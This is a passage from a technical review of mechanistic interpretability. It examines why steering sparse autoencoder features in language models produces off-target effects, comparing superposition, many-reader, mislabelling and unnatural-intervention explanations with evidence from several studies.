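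Real text only approximates this case, but the trained network showed the same pattern. "December" contributed to the estimate of "Christmas" when both were present. In a passage that mentioned all twelve months, the months' contributions nearly cancelled, so "Christmas" was not falsely detected. The word "Beatles" was almost impossible to recover when it was the only word in the input, but related words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. A ReLU still suppressed false detections in passages with similar words but no "Beatles".

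An experimenter who steered the network by turning up "December" would also raise its estimate of "Christmas", because the two features overlap. The network has learned to use this overlap, and on ordinary text it helps, though from the geometry alone it looks like interference. Something similar could connect abortion and immigration in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The evidence comes from a one-layer autoencoder trained to reproduce its input, and a language model does much more. The result also does not apply to all overlap. In one version of the network, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the ReLU to filter out interference. The network had both useful and harmful overlap, sometimes for the same word.

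In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) makes the stronger claim that overlapping directions encode how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy alongside "birthday" but anxiety alongside "diagnosis", and Claflin proposes that networks store such combinations in the same space as the concepts. To test this, he gave an SAE an extra module that uses combinations of features, including products of pairs, to improve the reconstruction. On a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, training the SAE and the module together reduced reconstruction error by 41.3%.

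Most of that gain probably does not come from interactions between concepts. When Claflin trained the module separately, simple linear combinations accounted for 95.5% of the improvement, and a larger SAE might have learned those too. He also adjusted one unit of the module that had responded especially strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. The effect on formal and emotional words showed an interaction between the two properties ($p = 0.027$), but it was very small, and he had picked the unit from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the same properties. Features in the jointly trained SAE overlapped about as much as those in an ordinary one. If overlap mainly stored combinations, one might have expected it to fall once a separate module could represent them. The study therefore gives some evidence that combinations of features matter, but little that overlap encodes them.

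### Finding the readers

The many-readers view can be made to fit any result if its defenders don't have to identify the readers. If a refusal feature damages arithmetic or spelling, they can suppose that some later component uses the feature for that task. Without further evidence, this only redescribes the side effect.

To make the view testable, its defenders would have to name a component that responds to the feature, show that the response helps the model on ordinary text, and show that the off-target effect depends on that response. Researchers already have methods for each step.

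Tracing connections between features is one way to find which later parts of a model may read a given feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features can write to all later layers. With attention patterns held fixed for a given prompt, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times the virtual weight between them. They can therefore list every later feature that a given feature pushes up or down.

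Many of the largest virtual weights turned out to be misleading. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjusted the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ for how the two fire together:

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the features' activations. A weight of 2 between features that never fire together scores zero. A weight of 0.1 scores 0.3 if the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is, is 3. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. However, very small weights can score highly if two features often fire together, and the measure handles inhibition poorly.

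Comparing the two lists could help distinguish the many-readers view from the superposition view. If a steering side effect travels through connections that also score highly on ordinary text, it probably uses readers the model has learned. If it travels through large virtual weights between features that never normally fire together, interference is the better explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues' graphs hold attention fixed, so this kind of tracing misses an important way a feature can act, which is by changing where an attention head attends. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, fill part of the gap. A head sets its attention by matching the query at one position against the keys at the positions it can attend to. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's decoder direction by the query and key weights of each head in the next layer, then calculate how much attention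 the feature, as a query, would give to every other feature as a key. They flag the feature as a specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys would receive more than 95% of its attention. A similar rule flags features that, as keys, attract unusually strong attention.

They applied this to two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that each feature had a specialist role in only a few heads. Ablating the flagged features supported the predictions. They compared each one with an unflagged feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Depending on the model and layer, removing a flagged query feature typically changed the head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its counterpart. For key features, the typical ratio was 9 to 37. These tests used only the prompt on which each feature fires most strongly and covered only the next layer.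 Still, if a feature has a specialist role in only a few heads per layer, researchers could check those heads one by one.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the traced graph, features for Texas appeared to combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features instead weakened the features for saying a capital and hardly affected the Texas features. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that later components use the state to look up a capital, for California as well as Texas. It does not show that the same Texas features also serve other kinds of question. The researchers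 caution that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that it studies the model through an imperfect replacement.

No comparable trace exists for the features with the most puzzling side effects. An experimenter could turn up the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini during arithmetic problems while holding components that might read it, one at a time, at the values they would have had without steering. If holding one component fixed restored the arithmetic but left the refusals in place, that component would carry the side effect. The many-readers view would then explain the damage, provided the component also responds to refusal on ordinary text and improves the model's predictions there. If the arithmetic recovered only when the experimenter held thousands of components fixed, most of them with no useful connection to refusal, superposition would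 be the better explanation.

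## The view that the label, not the feature, is wrong

Researchers judge whether an effect is off-target by comparing it with the feature's label, a short description usually written by another language model. If the label is wrong, an effect that looks off-target may fit the concept the feature actually represents. The "anti-abortion" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would be an example if it represents social conservatism more broadly.

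### How a language model writes a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure for labelling SAE features. They run a model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they show an explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

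To check a label, researchers give it to a second model along with other excerpts. In one test, detection, the second model decides whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In another, fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the feature fires on. Both tests measure how well the label predicts firing, so a label could get a perfect score even if the feature had no effect on the output of the model that contains it.

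The same texts can also produce different labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled a feature of a Qwen3 model "AI self-disclaimer". When they repeated the labelling blind on the same samples, they got two other labels.

### What a label can leave out

Many labels don't cover a feature's weak activations because the explainer is given only the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label, based on such texts, was about buffers that separate or protect things. When the explainer was given texts from the whole range of activations, its label also covered zones, cushions, and the words "buff" and "Buffy". The broader label was 93% accurate on the detection test, compared with 74% for the narrow one.

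Showing the explainer a wider range of texts does not always improve the label. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led the explainer to describe prepositions and articles instead. That label's detection accuracy was 54%, close to guessing, while the label based on the texts that activated the feature most strongly scored 89%.

A narrow label can make legitimate effects look off-target. If the anti-abortion feature fires strongly on abortion and weakly on other conservative causes, a label based on the texts that activate it most would be too narrow. But a more complete label can also be evidence against a feature. "Buffer" and "Buffy" share letters but not a meaning, so a label that covers both suggests that the feature has poor activation purity.

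Labels also tend to name a topic without specifying whether the feature makes the model speak for or against it. In *Steering LLMs?*, the experimenters turned up a feature labelled "alcohol" and asked Gemma 2 9B how to say "good evening" in French. The model correctly answered "Bonsoir", then warned that excessive drinking is bad for one's health. The label gives the right topic, but an experimenter could not predict from it whether the model would encourage drinking or warn against it.

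Correlations can also miss a direction's sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tests SAEs on toy models with known features, points out that a direction and its exact opposite match a feature equally well when the comparison ignores sign, even though steering with them has opposite effects. In one toy model, the best-matching direction pointed the wrong way, and steering along it had a measured effect of exactly zero because a ReLU at the output removed the negative values.

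*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a coefficient that relates a feature's activation to the model's answer. Slight steering with the features that had the largest coefficients had an effect of the opposite sign to the coefficient in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, and 50% is the rate expected by chance.

The third problem is that labels describe what turns a feature on, which may differ from what the feature does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. Both descriptions fit a feature that promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone with only the label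 "business competition" would count the words about war as an off-target effect.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov measured how often the tokens on which a feature fires are also those it promotes. They started with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation to a feature's decoder direction and then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives the tokens that the direction would promote if it went straight to the output. Let $\ell$ be the top 20 of these tokens.

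The input score compares this list with the feature's activating texts. They take up to 100 texts in which the feature fires strongly and find the token in each on which it fires most. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also in $\ell$:

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether turning the feature up actually promotes the tokens in $\ell$. They run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature there. They then find the highest-ranked token from $\ell$ in the model's predictions. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, they compute

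$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

A token with a high probability also ranks near the top, so the first factor is close to 1. A high output score therefore means that steering made one of the expected tokens very likely.

A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at low and medium strength had no visible effect on how the model continued "She saw a". At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

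With the label "primary", the repeated "school" looks like an off-target effect. A more accurate label would be "the previous word is 'primary'", which makes "school" the expected next word. This correction works because the new label covers both when the feature fires and what effect it has, and still names one concept.

The second feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Its top logit-lens tokens are all forms of "hair", but none of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among them. At a suitable strength, the model continued the same prompt with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it only repeated "hair". A label based on the activating tokens could easily have left out this effect on the output.

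Arad, Mueller and Belinkov sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, features scored low on both. One would expect this pattern if early layers mostly represent what the text contains and late layers mostly determine the next token.

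Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In a plot of the two scores, most lie close to one axis or the other, though the paper gives no percentage. One of the exceptions, in layer 18 of the smaller model, fires on "contact" and has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. Steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", which often follows "contact". This feature seems to work much like the "primary" feature, except that its top 20 tokens include "lenses".

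These scores compare tokens, and different tokens can belong to the same concept. A feature for France might fire on "Paris" and "Lyon" and promote "French" and "France". Its input score would be zero, even though one label would describe both what it fires on and what it promotes. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, because it ignores what later layers do with the direction. The researchers answer that many early features have coherent token lists, which a high input score requires. Their results are good evidence that features usually promote different tokens from the ones they fire on, but weaker evidence that the concepts differ.

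### What filtering by output score improved

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov then used the output score to choose features for AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a concept. They tested 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A judge model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

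| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but this is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores. Filtering improved the researchers' own scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the improvement over the published score was there before any filtering.

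The researchers suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge could explain why their unfiltered scores were higher. Choosing the steering strength separately for each concept may also have raised the scores, since according to *Steering LLMs?*, AxBench used one strength for all features. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting include them, so part of the gain may come from dropping difficult concepts.

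The output score is a sensible way to find features that do something recognisable, but it does not measure effect purity. It depends on the rank and probability of one expected token after one neutral prompt. The "hair" feature would keep its score of 0.808 if it also ruined the model's arithmetic, because the score measures only the intended effect. AxBench's other ratings would detect incoherent text, but the judge's instructions for the third rating cover only whether the answer is on the right topic, so a wrong answer to a mathematics problem could still get full marks.

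### Labels based on effects

If the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effects, the label could be written from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. VocabProj gives the explainer the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest for the feature. TokenChange turns the feature up on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits change most.

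The researchers tested the labels in two ways. In the firing test, a model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the second five. In the effect test, the researchers steer the model with the feature and, separately, with each of two random features, then ask a judge which of the three sets of texts matches the label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the effect test.

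| SAE features | Label from activating texts | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP layers | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP layers | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

Labels based on effects did six to seven points better for Gemma, but the differences in the other three rows were smaller and did not always favour them. Effect-based labels were much worse at predicting when features fire. For the Llama features, 56.4% of the labels from activating texts passed the firing test, compared with 20.2% for VocabProj and 25.4% for TokenChange. Combining the kinds of evidence usually gave the best results.

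Gaps this small weaken the view that bad labels explain most off-target effects. Even in the best case, the residual-stream features of Llama 3.1 8B, the judge matched the label to the right texts only about two-thirds of the time. Some of the mismatches are probably noise, since each text had at most 25 tokens and the researchers call the test fairly noisy. They also did not distinguish the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses, so these labels too can omit the direction of the effect.

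Paulo and colleagues score labels by their effects in a different way, which they call intervention scoring. A scorer model reads text from the steered model and from the unsteered one, and the score is how much more probable the label becomes after the steered text. If $z$ is the label, $i$ a steered text and $g$ an unsteered one, then averaged over prompts

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

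A label that is four times as probable after steered text would score $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. Features are compared only at a fixed size of change in the model's output probabilities, because strong enough steering could make any feature produce the same easily described text every time.

One feature of Gemma 2 9B made the model write words associated with reputation, although the texts it fired on had no simple description. Across features, the intervention score correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing score, so features that were harder to describe by their firing were on average a little easier to describe by their effects. But the two scores used different labels for the same feature, one written from its activating texts and one from its effects, so the correlation does not show how well an ordinary label predicts the results of steering.

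Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measured that more directly. They rate each label on four properties. Clarity is whether a model can use the label to write texts that activate the feature. Responsiveness is whether texts about the concept activate the feature more than others do, and purity is whether strong activations occur only on such texts. The fourth property, faithfulness, is whether changing the feature makes the concept appear more often in the output:

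$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max\big(\max(R) - R_0,\; 0\big)}{1 - R_0}$$

$R_0$ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R$ is the list of shares at the other settings. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs at zero and in 30% at the best setting, the score is $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$.

In a comparison of labels for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness measured how well a label described a feature's effect, while clarity and purity measured how well it described the feature's firing. The researchers' own labels, based on activating texts, scored 0.21 on faithfulness and 0.69 on purity. Labels based on the unembedding matrix, which resemble VocabProj, scored 0.29 and 0.61. Giving the explainer 50 activating texts instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 and purity from 0.67 to 0.71, but faithfulness stayed at 0.17.

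Faithfulness uses only the setting at which the concept appears most often, so it can't detect side effects. Puri and colleagues also say it is poorly suited to components that suppress a concept. A low score may mean either that the label is wrong or that the feature has little effect on anything.

### Choosing features with human tags

*Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) complicates this picture by changing how features are chosen. It replaces the explainer model with tags that people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature counts as predicting a tag on a post if it fires on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. Every nonzero activation counts equally, so weak activations are no longer ignored.

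The procedure then scores how well each feature matches each tag, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common the tag is:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct predictions, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The experiments set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so a false alarm for a tag on 1% of posts counts about ten times as much as a miss. This strongly favors features that don't fire on other topics. The method discards tags with too few posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keeps the 50 best matches for each site.

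At several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well on AxBench as the published LoRA result, though still below prompting. Removing the output score, the only step that tests a feature's effects, reduced performance only modestly. Features chosen purely by what they fire on also steered better than random features when both kept their original automatic labels.

This seems to conflict with the conclusion in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that activations help little in predicting which features steer well. But the input score measures whether a feature fires on the same tokens it promotes, while a tag describes the topic of a whole post. A baseball feature might fire on "pitcher" and promote "inning", and would then match the tag well despite a low input score. Texts also tend to stay on one topic, so a feature that detects baseball helps predict more words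 about baseball. What a feature fires on and what it promotes may therefore match more often for broad topics than for single words.

The result covers only the clearest matches in two layers of one model, and the same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Some labels remained wrong or too broad. Turning up a feature labelled "equipment" produced holiday advice about shoes, and turning up one labelled "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge gave both outputs a zero on whether they included the labelled concept. If the "equipment" feature represents shoes, AxBench counted an error in the label as a failure of steering.

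### When a new label is a real correction

Relabelling could explain away any side effect if a label could be a list. The label "refusal, and mistakes in arithmetic" would cover what the refusal feature does in Phi-3 Mini, but a feature that needs such a list does not represent a single concept. FADE, the framework by Puri and colleagues, explicitly allows a feature to encode several unrelated topics as long as its description includes all of them, so a perfect score would not prove that a feature is monosemantic.

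A new label corrects the old one only if it names a single concept and predicts effects beyond those used to write it. "The previous word is 'primary'" meets this standard, since it implies that other common continuations should become more likely, as well as "school". The label "social conservatism" could meet it for the anti-abortion feature. It predicts that steering would also shift answers on subjects such as gun control, and an experimenter could check this.

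No comparable label fits the refusal feature. "Declining to do what the user asks" would fit the refusals but not the benchmark results, because the steered model attempted those problems and got them wrong. The label view is therefore a plausible explanation for effects on neighbouring topics but a poor one for a general loss of accuracy.

### Two labels for one feature

Correcting the label can also undermine the claim it was supposed to save, that the feature is monosemantic in the simple sense of standing for one concept. A feature that needs one label for what turns it on and another for what it does no longer fits that description. For example, a feature that fires only on business competition but promotes talk of war involves two concepts, even if both labels are correct.

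One reply is that detecting a concept and influencing the output are both legitimate roles for a feature. A smoke alarm responds to smoke and produces noise without having two meanings. A language model likewise needs some components that detect what the text contains and others that influence the next word. The pattern across layers in Gemma 2 fits this division. On this account, the "primary" feature is a good detector, the "hair" feature is good at influencing the output, and it is a mistake to expect either to do both.

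How often the reply is needed depends on how often the two labels differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 features of Gemma 2 2B whose descriptions had passed both tests, and compared by hand what each feature was said to fire on with what it was said to do. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases, and in another 23% the description of the effects was a broader version of the other. In all these cases, one label could probably cover both. In a further 23%, the two descriptions combined into something more specific, as with "trade war". In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation.

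The reply works well for features like the "trade war" one, but it weakens the meaning of "monosemantic". The feature now follows one rule, to promote talk of war when the text is about competition, rather than standing for one concept. The rule still makes the feature understandable, but an observer cannot work out its effect from the texts on which it fires. For the 13% with unrelated descriptions, nobody has yet stated a rule.

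The distinction between detectors and actuators also explains only why a feature's effect differs from what activates it, not why one feature has several unrelated effects. If a feature both raises refusals and damages arithmetic, labeling it by what it does instead of what activates it doesn't explain why it does both.

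## Whether steering tests the feature or pushes the model into unnatural states

Most of the off-target effects described so far appeared when experimenters turned a feature up, often well beyond its usual range or in texts where it would not normally fire. If the effects occur only under such conditions, they are weak evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use. If a feature mixes concepts, or if many later components read it, its effects should be scattered at ordinary strengths too. If superposition causes the scatter, most of it should disappear when the feature is no stronger than usual and active only where it normally fires. The label view makes no prediction about strength, since a better label changes only how people describe the effects.

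An intervention can be unnatural in strength, when it sets the feature to values the model never produces, or in context, when it activates the feature in a text where it would otherwise be inactive. The two often occur together but have different consequences.

### Four interventions on one feature

Suppose a feature has a current activation of $f$, a largest observed activation of 5 and a decoder direction $d$ of length one. An experimenter can add a constant to the activation, clamp it to a multiple of its maximum, rescale it where the feature is active, or remove the feature. The last two columns give the intended activation after each intervention, first at a token where the feature was inactive and then at a token where its activation was 4.

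| Intervention | Change to the activations | Value if $f$ was 0 | Value if $f$ was 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 5 | $5d$ | 5 | 9 |
| Clamping to twice the maximum | $(10 - f)\,d$ | 10 | 10 |
| Doubling where active | $f\,d$ | 0 | 8 |
| Removing | $-f\,d$ | 0 | 0 |

Adding a constant makes the same change in every context, so any difference between the results must come from the rest of the model.

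Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value, so the size of the change depends on the feature's value beforehand. It often moves the activations furthest from normal, because experimenters tend to choose large multiples. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

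Rescaling a feature's activations preserves where the feature fires and the relative sizes of those activations. Doubling them pushes the feature above its observed maximum only at tokens where its activation was already more than half that maximum.

Removing a feature sets it to zero, which is its value on most tokens, but normal values can still form an abnormal combination. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example in which the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about 41% further from the centre than the edge is. Removing a feature that always accompanies others could similarly produce a combination that never occurs naturally.

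Rescaling or removing a feature has no effect where the feature is inactive, so if a refusal feature is inactive on arithmetic problems, neither intervention can damage the model's arithmetic. A feature that fires only on its concept can therefore change answers on other topics only when someone adds or clamps it, which activates it where it would not naturally fire, even if the intervention is weak. Rescaling and removal can still reveal off-target effects, but only in texts that contain the feature's concept.

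How far a push takes the model from normal also depends on its length relative to the activation. If a push of length $\alpha$ is at right angles to the activation $h$, it lengthens the activation by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (\alpha/\lVert h\rVert)^2}$ and turns it through an angle of $\arctan(\alpha/\lVert h\rVert)$. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model talk about the tower, reports that steering worked best at about half the length of a typical activation, and only in a narrow range. By these formulas, such a push lengthens the activation by 12% and turns it by 27°. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's work on Qwen3, some pushes along a single feature lengthened activations by more than half and turned them by about 50°.

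A push of that size also weakens whatever else the model was representing, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem, even when those features don't overlap with the steered one. Later components receive the residual stream after a normalisation step that roughly divides out its length. If the push makes the stream 57% longer, every feature at right angles to the push reaches those components at about 64% of its former strength.

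### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the right behaviour through a route the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that takes in a number $x$ and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

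Unit $h_1$ carries the number but does not affect the output. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. The number reaches the output only through $h_3$.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 3 and replaces the component of $h$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value from a run on 5. The projection of $h$ on $v$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $\tfrac{5-3}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$. The hidden units change from $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(4, 1, 3)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 5$.

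This is the output for an input of 5, so $v$ appears to carry the number. But $h_3$ still holds 3. The swap worked by turning on $h_2$, which no real input activates. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $h_2$ dormant. They acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this toy network, because one could rotate the hidden units so that $v$ actually carried the number. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

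Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that the layer 8 MLP contributes little. The team nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction in that MLP that would make the model favour the wrong name. The table shows how much of the logit gap between the right and wrong names each swap removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

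| What they swapped | Gap removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore | 0% | 0% |
| Only the rest of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a far larger effect than swapping the whole MLP, which would make no sense if the MLP normally carried the signal. Most of the effect also required both parts of the direction together, as in the toy network. There was much less reason to doubt the direction in the residual stream, since it removed 127.5% of the gap even without the part that the output weights map to zero.

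SAE features are less prone to this illusion. DAS searches for directions that have a chosen effect, so it can find one that works through a dormant pathway. Ordinary SAE training doesn't use the model's outputs, and a direction along which real activations never vary doesn't help reconstruct them. It would also be a strange coincidence if amplifying a feature that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge made a model talk about the bridge through an unrelated pathway.

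However, a push can activate a dormant component without pointing along a dormant direction. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a network classifies inputs as A or B by summing three ReLU units. The third unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero on all natural inputs. Adding the difference between the two class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class-B activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ raises the third unit to 0.5, and this unit alone makes the network answer A.

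In an extended version with a third class, C, the same intervention produces A in some contexts and C in others, including some where C would not otherwise be the output. This is an off-target effect, and the direction that causes it is the average difference between A and B. The example proves that such effects are possible, but it was constructed by hand and doesn't show how common they are in language models.

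### How outputs respond to larger pushes

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length constant. The output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, which is equivalent to adding a perpendicular vector 84% as long as the activation. They call this flat region an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

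One proposed explanation is that the model corrects small errors, as it would need to if superposition constantly produced interference. The report also allows for more trivial explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on activations it never normally has. *Activation plateaus*, a study from a 2025 research fellowship, describes a similar pattern in which little changes for most of the way from one real input to another, and then there is a sudden shift.

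Because of plateaus, the first-order rule that effects grow in proportion to the push does not always hold. A small push may have almost no visible effect, while a slightly larger one can move the model off the plateau and change many outputs at once. Experimenters usually increase the strength until they see an effect, which may be the point at which the model leaves the plateau. Leaving a plateau is another possible reason for the sudden loss of accuracy in Phi-3 Mini at high clamp values.

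Steering might push the model into an unnatural state even if every feature stays at a plausible value. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested activations built by combining SAE features. GPT-2 responded to them more normally when they matched some statistical and geometric properties of real activations. But they still had less pronounced plateaus, which are regions around an activation where small changes barely affect later layers.

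Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that pushing an activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in such comparisons. Pushing one activation towards another also subtracts the original, and this subtraction has a large effect of its own.

They connect this with an earlier finding by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that ablating features affects a model much more than doubling them. Ablation and doubling push the activations equally far in opposite directions, so under the first-order rule their effects should be equal in size. The difference suggests that ablation is more disruptive than it looks, even though it never takes a feature outside its normal range.

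Lee and Heimersheim measured how sensitive GPT-2 small is to SAE features that are inactive in the text. Over about 2 million tokens, they pushed layer 6 activations along each feature's decoder direction. This changed the output more than pushing in completely random directions. For a fairer comparison, they also pushed along the difference between two artificial activations whose coordinates vary together as they do in real activations. Whether SAE features changed the output more than these directions depended on the SAE, and features from sparser SAEs had larger effects.

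Some of a feature's influence may therefore come from pointing along directions in which activations commonly vary, rather than from anything specific to its concept. If so, a large total effect is weak evidence that the model uses the feature as a unit. The study measured only the overall change in probabilities, so it does not show whether SAE features have more concentrated effects than the artificial directions.

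### Steering that stays near normal activations

If unnatural activations cause side effects, steering that keeps activations closer to normal should reduce those side effects. Several studies have tried this by steering along the curve where natural activations lie.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how language models represent the normal distributions they predict. It steered the representation of a distribution with a mean of 300 towards that of one with a mean of 700, aiming to stop at 500 and keep the spread at 100. The natural activations for these means lie on a curve. Steering in a straight line reached the intended mean but left the curve, and had the off-target effect of making the predicted distribution much too wide. Steering along the curve also moved the mean but kept the distribution close to its original shape, so the extra width came from the straight path.

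*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found a similar contrast on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to the activations produced answers that resembled the model's normal ones, while straight steering did not. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which learns the curve without labels, scores a path $\gamma$ by its average distance from the outputs the model plausibly produces, $\mathcal{M}$:

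$$E(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{dist}\big(\gamma(t), \mathcal{M}\big)\,dt$$

A low score does not guarantee that steering affects only the intended concept. An experimenter who meant to change only the model's answers about abortion could also make it oppose immigration, in text that is still fluent and natural.

Restoring the activation's original length is a simpler correction, but it probably helps less. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), plain addition changes the activation's length, while spherical steering rotates the activation without changing its length. When the two methods are matched, adding a vector and then restoring the length gives exactly the same result as spherical steering. Components that normalise the stream before reading it respond mainly to its direction, so the next layer would receive nearly the same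 input with or without the correction.

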